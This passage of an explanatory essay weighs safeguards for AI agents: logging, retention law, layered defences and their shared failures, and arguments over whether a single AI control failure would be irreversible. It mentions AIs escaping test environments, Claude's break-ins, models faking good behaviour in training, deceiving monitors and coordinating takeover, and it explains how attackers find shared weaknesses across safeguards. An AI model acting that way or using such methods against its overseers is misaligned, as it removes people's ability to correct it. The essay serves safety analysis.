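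Reviewing logs more often would shorten the delay before staff notice an incident. If they review an agent's log every 60 days, an incident goes unnoticed for an average of 30 days and as many as 60, even if reviewers miss nothing. A check that runs before each action removes that delay for the cases it recognises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. In October the company also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

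Outsiders know about these incidents mainly because Anthropic looked for and reported them. As Rijo notes, the company was both the investigator and the subject of the investigation. Tamper-evident logs could help. If Anthropic gave an outside auditor a new root every day, the auditor could later confirm that nobody had removed or edited a transcript, but could not confirm that the company had logged every run.

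### Privacy and how long to keep records

Answering all four questions about Alice's agent requires a log that contains her mail, including messages from clients who never agreed to have them logged. The log is also a valuable target for thieves, because it holds in one place what would otherwise be spread across several systems. European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and often gives people a right to have it erased.

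Deleting records early protects privacy but can make an incident impossible to investigate. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it might never have learned about the tip. The police would still have had the message but might not have been able to find out who sent it.

A tree-structured log makes this conflict less severe. The office can delete the text of an old email and leave its digest in the tree, so auditors can still check everything else. Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that nobody deleted anything else. Someone could still recover a short text, such as a phone number, from its digest by computing the digest of every possible number until one matched. The logging program can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before computing its digest, and deleting that value along with the text.

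The office could keep the list of actions, times and agents for a year but delete the contents of emails after three months, unless an investigation needs them. It could also encrypt the contents, require two people to approve opening them, and log each opening. An investigator who arrived in the fourth month would still learn that agent 7 had sent three files to an outsider, but not what the stranger's email had told it to do.

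### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The category includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and some police work, but probably not an ordinary mail agent. The companies that supply and use these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

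The Act leaves most of the log's contents to the supplier, but for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the log must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't require any of these logs to be tamper-evident, so a company could comply with a log that its own administrator can rewrite.

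Two American states have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report incidents. Under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

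The false tip would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident in California, where the term covers events such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. For comparison, the nine days Anthropic took to tell the police would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's. Neither deadline would have covered the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the tip, because both start only once a developer knows of an incident or has good reason to believe one happened. A developer that rarely reads its logs could therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet both deadlines.

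## When safeguards fail together, and when one failure is too many

People also have to write, configure and maintain gates, fallbacks and logs, so the argument that no complex system can be fully secured applies to these safeguards too. If the gate around Alice's agent may be flawed, the office seems to need a second gate to check the first, and a third to check the second.

Safeguards sometimes cause serious failures. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The software ran deep inside the operating system to watch for intruders, and a fault at that level could crash the whole machine.

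### Whether safeguards need safeguards of their own

The usual reply is that a safeguard can be much smaller and simpler than the system it guards. Suppose the software around Alice's agent has a million lines, and the gate makes up 1,000 of them. At the usual rate of at least 15 bugs per 1,000 lines, the gate has at least 15 bugs and the whole system at least 15,000. At the rate Williams-King and colleagues give for NASA's most critical software, the gate would have a 1% chance of containing any bugs. NASA spends about $75 per line each year, which would come to about $75,000 a year for the gate, an amount a large company could afford, but about $75 million for the whole system.

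A safeguard may also need much less information than the system it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers can monitor a nuclear reactor's core through a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow, without modelling everything inside it. They suggest applying the same idea repeatedly, so that each guard has its own guard. For example, a timer could cut off the agent's tools if the gate stops responding, and the timer needs no information about email. Each added guard can be simpler than the last, until one is simple enough for people to check completely. Some risk always remains, but it can be far smaller than the risk from the agent alone.

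This reply works only if checking an action is easier than choosing it. A short program can compare an account number with an approved list, but it can't determine whether a business plan will quietly harm some of the company's clients. A guard that could evaluate the plan might have to be as complicated as the agent.

A simple guard can also meet its requirements exactly and still cause harm if those requirements are wrong. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that a system met its requirements, and the accidents came instead from requirements that were wrong or incomplete. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. Its designers had not properly dealt with that hazard, and more careful programming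 would not have helped.

### The arithmetic of layers

Designers who can't make one safeguard reliable enough often add others, an approach called defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers without saying how much each one helps.

Suppose an attack has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails against one attack in 100. If the failures are independent, so that one makes the others no more likely, all three fail together once in a million attacks. Now suppose that all three run on the same computer, and that one attack in 1,000 takes over that computer and switches them all off. If *c* is the chance of this shared cause, *p* is each safeguard's own failure rate and *n* is the number of safeguards, the chance that an attack succeeds is

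*c* + (1 − *c*) · *p*<sup>n</sup>.

| Safeguards | Successful attacks, no shared cause | Successful attacks, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

With three safeguards, the shared cause makes a successful attack about 1,000 times as likely. Adding a fourth on the same computer would reduce the risk by only 0.1%. Moving one of the three to a separate computer would cut it to about one in 91,000, provided the attack on the first computer doesn't also reach the second.

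These rates assume that attackers choose their attacks at random. An attacker trying to get past all three safeguards will look for the shared cause. Finding it takes about 1,000 random attempts on average, compared with a million to beat three independent safeguards at once. At 10p an attempt, the search costs £100 instead of £100,000, and once found, the attack may work every time. The shared cause might be an administrator's password, a supplier's update or a missing rule.

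Even independent safeguards can give much less protection than multiplying their failure rates would imply. Suppose the system reports which safeguard blocked each attempt, and the attacker can combine the tricks that beat each one. The attacker then needs about 100 attempts per safeguard, or 300 in all, instead of a million. A thief can open a combination lock in the same way if each wheel clicks at the right number. Designers can make this harder by having the system give the same refusal whichever safeguard blocked the attempt.

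### Safeguards built on the same model

Developers may use one copy of a language model to write software, a second to look for flaws and a third to monitor the result. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that the copies will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second and third may miss a flaw that the first introduces.

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The programs failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

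*Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a repeat of this experiment with AI, in which five coding agents running 23 models wrote 48 versions of the program. These versions also shared many failures. In another study, researchers gave 224 problems to 12 models and combined five programs by majority vote. This reduced errors less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. For example, if five independent programs were each wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong 0.9% of the time. With less than half of that improvement, the error rate would stay above 5.4%.

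More capable models may make this worse, because across many pairs of models, errors become more similar as ability rises. Choosing a filter for an agent therefore involves a trade-off. In the PromptArmor experiments, GPT-4.1 filtered its own input much better than the older GPT-3.5 did, but a prompt that fools GPT-4.1 may fool both the agent and its filter.

Methods for making the models themselves safe can also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven such methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. The three cheapest methods train a model on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI, or on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that pretends to behave well during training, so a developer who used all three would have fewer separate layers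 of protection than it seemed.

Dung and Mai found a better combination in debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which researchers identify and alter patterns of activity inside a model. Only one of the seven conditions, a model learning something dangerous from its safety training, would clearly make both fail. They reached these judgements by reasoning, not experiment, and it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

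Fixed rules are less likely to share a model's mistakes, since a persuasive email has no effect on a program that compares account numbers. But a rule and a model can both miss something their designers never considered. There is also little data on how often different kinds of safeguard fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a test of seven defences against jailbreaks in which the apparent links between defences depended on how the researchers labelled the results. They concluded that they could not tell from their data why some defences failed together.

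### When extra safeguards cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will inevitably have serious accidents, even if only rarely. These systems are interactively complex, so their parts can affect each other in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Adding a safeguard can make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail.

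In 1966, at the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor near Detroit, a piece of metal that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied similar reasoning to guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to hire more guards. Sagan argued that this could backfire because a new guard might help thieves from the inside, guards might leave the work to each other, and managers who felt safer might take more risks.

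Adding guards can make a site less secure, because any guard might be an insider. Suppose thieves are certain to attack, each guard independently has a 50% chance of missing them, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being an insider who lets them in. The thieves' chance of success is 3.6% with five guards and 1.1% with nine, but it rises to 2.0% with 20, because by then each extra guard adds more insider risk than protection. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the one in which a single cause defeats several guards.

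Alice's confidence in a new filter could easily lead her to give the agent access to the company's bank account, which may leave her in more danger than before she installed the filter.

Other researchers thought Perrow too pessimistic. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did complex, dangerous work with very few serious accidents, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found that staff trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported mistakes without fear of punishment. In an emergency, the person who knew most about the problem made the decision, whatever their rank.

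These findings show that people can run some dangerous systems well for years, but not that they can do so forever. Their success also depends on practice. A carrier's crew lands aircraft thousands of times and can learn from every near miss, but the operators of a new kind of AI have no such experience.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two views as complementary and advise designers to make sure safeguards loosen the connections in a system. If Alice's gate holds each outgoing payment for an hour, people have time to notice a mistake. But if it automatically shuts down every agent in the company when one misbehaves, it creates a new way for failures to spread.

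### The argument that no failure is acceptable

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that people could not learn from mistakes in this way with a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people at almost everything. Their argument has five steps:

1. Cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, because people can usually bear the losses and do better next time.
2. A single failure of the safeguards on a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it.
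3. Those safeguards must therefore never fail.
4. Every security system eventually fails.
5. No safeguards can therefore make such an AI safe enough.

The account of cybersecurity is broadly right, but engineers also build systems in which a single failure would be catastrophic, and they don't require the chance of failure to be zero. The allowed chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in normal conditions was one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. Bloomfield and Rushby give a limit of one failure per billion flight hours for the most critical aircraft systems. If 5,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, we would expect a system that just met this limit to fail 0.45 times across the fleet.

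Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, gives the everyday example of drinking bottled water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker would have no chance to learn from the mistake. People drink bottled water anyway because poisoning is extremely unlikely. The probability of a failure that would be final therefore has to be very low, but it doesn't have to be zero.

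Even if every security system fails eventually, the chance of failure in any particular century could be tiny. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker expect at best a "probabilistically safe system", and Yampolskiy later wrote that this isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. That is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and applied consistently, it would rule out any activity with even a remote chance of causing human extinction.

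A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to show that the chance of failure is low enough. To be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in a million attempts, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure. Those attempts would also have to resemble the ones the safeguard will face in use, including attacks by an opponent more capable than the testers. Yampolskiy's case is more convincing as an argument that people can't demonstrate a system is safe than as an argument that safe systems are impossible. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who objected that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

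### Whether a failure would be final

The most important premise is that people could not recover from a failure. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker treat control of the AI as all or nothing. But an attack can get past one safeguard without people losing control for good. For example, an AI might deceive its monitor and still lack the access it needs to do anything irreversible.

Carlsmith tries to identify when a failure would become irreversible, and suggests that it would be when AI systems could kill or permanently disempower everyone if they tried. This could happen in four ways:

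- One AI could succeed alone.
- Several AIs could succeed by coordinating.
- Several could succeed without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
- The same could happen over a longer period, which would give people more time to notice and respond.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever in the first position, by keeping the rest of the world powerful enough to resist it. But people may need other AIs to do the resisting. If those guards could coordinate with the AI they are guarding against, people would only have replaced the first danger with the second. Using copies of one model as guards would worsen the dangers that don't require coordination, because whatever led one copy to misbehave might affect the others at about the same time.

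Before AI systems reach that level, people can learn from their failures, for example by catching an AI trying to gain power and working out why. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that even if developers of early general-purpose AI can't reliably produce a model with the right aims, they can set up many ways to detect and correct one with the wrong aims. This requires somebody to notice in time, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of Claude's real break-ins.

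In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) warns that the means of correction can also fail. NASA designed the Viking 1 probe, which landed on Mars in 1976, to receive new software by radio because no engineer could reach it to make repairs. In November 1982, NASA sent an update to help with the probe's ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

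Yudkowsky also doubts that tests on weaker AIs will reveal enough about stronger ones. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because a dishonest person has good reason to repay the ten. Likewise, an AI that can't yet overpower people has a reason to behave well whatever its aims. Williams-King and colleagues describe a similar problem with malicious software, which often checks whether it is running in an analyst's test environment and does nothing harmful if it is.

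Critics reply that a gap between tests and real use doesn't make the tests worthless. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by one of Yudkowsky's readers, expects people to learn a lot about controlling AI from trial and error. Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a difficult project that succeeded on its first attempt because engineers had practised enough in less dangerous conditions. Yudkowsky answers that NASA understood spacecraft much better than anyone understands AI, and still lost the Mars Observer in 1993 after years of preparation. The probable cause was fuel vapour that leaked slowly during the 11-month flight, which tests on Earth had not reproduced.

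Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from earlier systems, but doubts they will learn enough. The spacecraft examples don't strongly support either side, since they show only that careful preparation sometimes works and sometimes doesn't.

### What to do about the remaining risk

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft recommend making attacks more expensive and repairing the flaws that attackers find. The history of SQL injection shows how well this can work. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, because a decade of breaches led developers to adopt better tools and safer default settings. To make repairs less likely to introduce new flaws, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that attackers and defenders work together continually on a system. But this approach works only when people can survive the failures, and the early breaches harmed people before developers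 improved their defenses.

Bloomfield and Rushby would instead surround an AI that nobody can fully trust with simpler parts that engineers can check. This sometimes removes a danger altogether. For example, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb, because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. They consider this a much stronger argument for safety than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. Similarly, Alice's agent can't empty the company's bank account if it has no way to make payments. Such a limit is much harder to find for an AI that people want to use for almost everything.

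Williams-King and colleagues want formal guarantees wherever failure would be catastrophic. People can check a proof before they switch the system on, rather than learning from a disaster, so proof is the most attractive option when the first failure could not be recovered from. But a proof doesn't ensure safety if its specification or assumptions are wrong, and nobody has produced one for a general-purpose AI.

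David C advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. Following this advice requires no new science. For example, a hospital can decide today that no language model will control its ventilators. It would give up any benefits the model might have brought, but Yampolskiy and Spellchecker think specialised AI could provide most of the benefits people want without general AI. However, an organisation can refuse only its own uses of AI, so the hospital's decision would not protect its patients from a dangerous AI that somebody else builds.

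For that reason, some people want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before building the most dangerous systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The same month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which has not become law, would ban superintelligent AI.

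If a failure would be irreversible, people have to prevent it before they build the system. But Yampolskiy and Spellchecker wrote in 2016 that a ban on building such an AI could not work, because cheaper hardware would eventually let small teams build one. In hacking, open models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so a delay that applied only to the leading companies might not last long. Any such rule also needs a test for whether safeguards are adequate, which brings back the problem of showing that a failure is unlikely enough.

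For an office agent, these proposals are largely compatible. Alice could limit what her agent can do, repair flaws as people find them and keep it away from payments. Supporters of the proposals disagree mainly about much more powerful systems. Their disagreement is over the factual question of whether people will learn enough from failures they can survive to prevent the first one they can't. If people do learn enough, repeated repair and well-chosen guards may be sufficient. Otherwise, people would need a guarantee that nobody yet knows how to provide, or would have to decide not to build the system.
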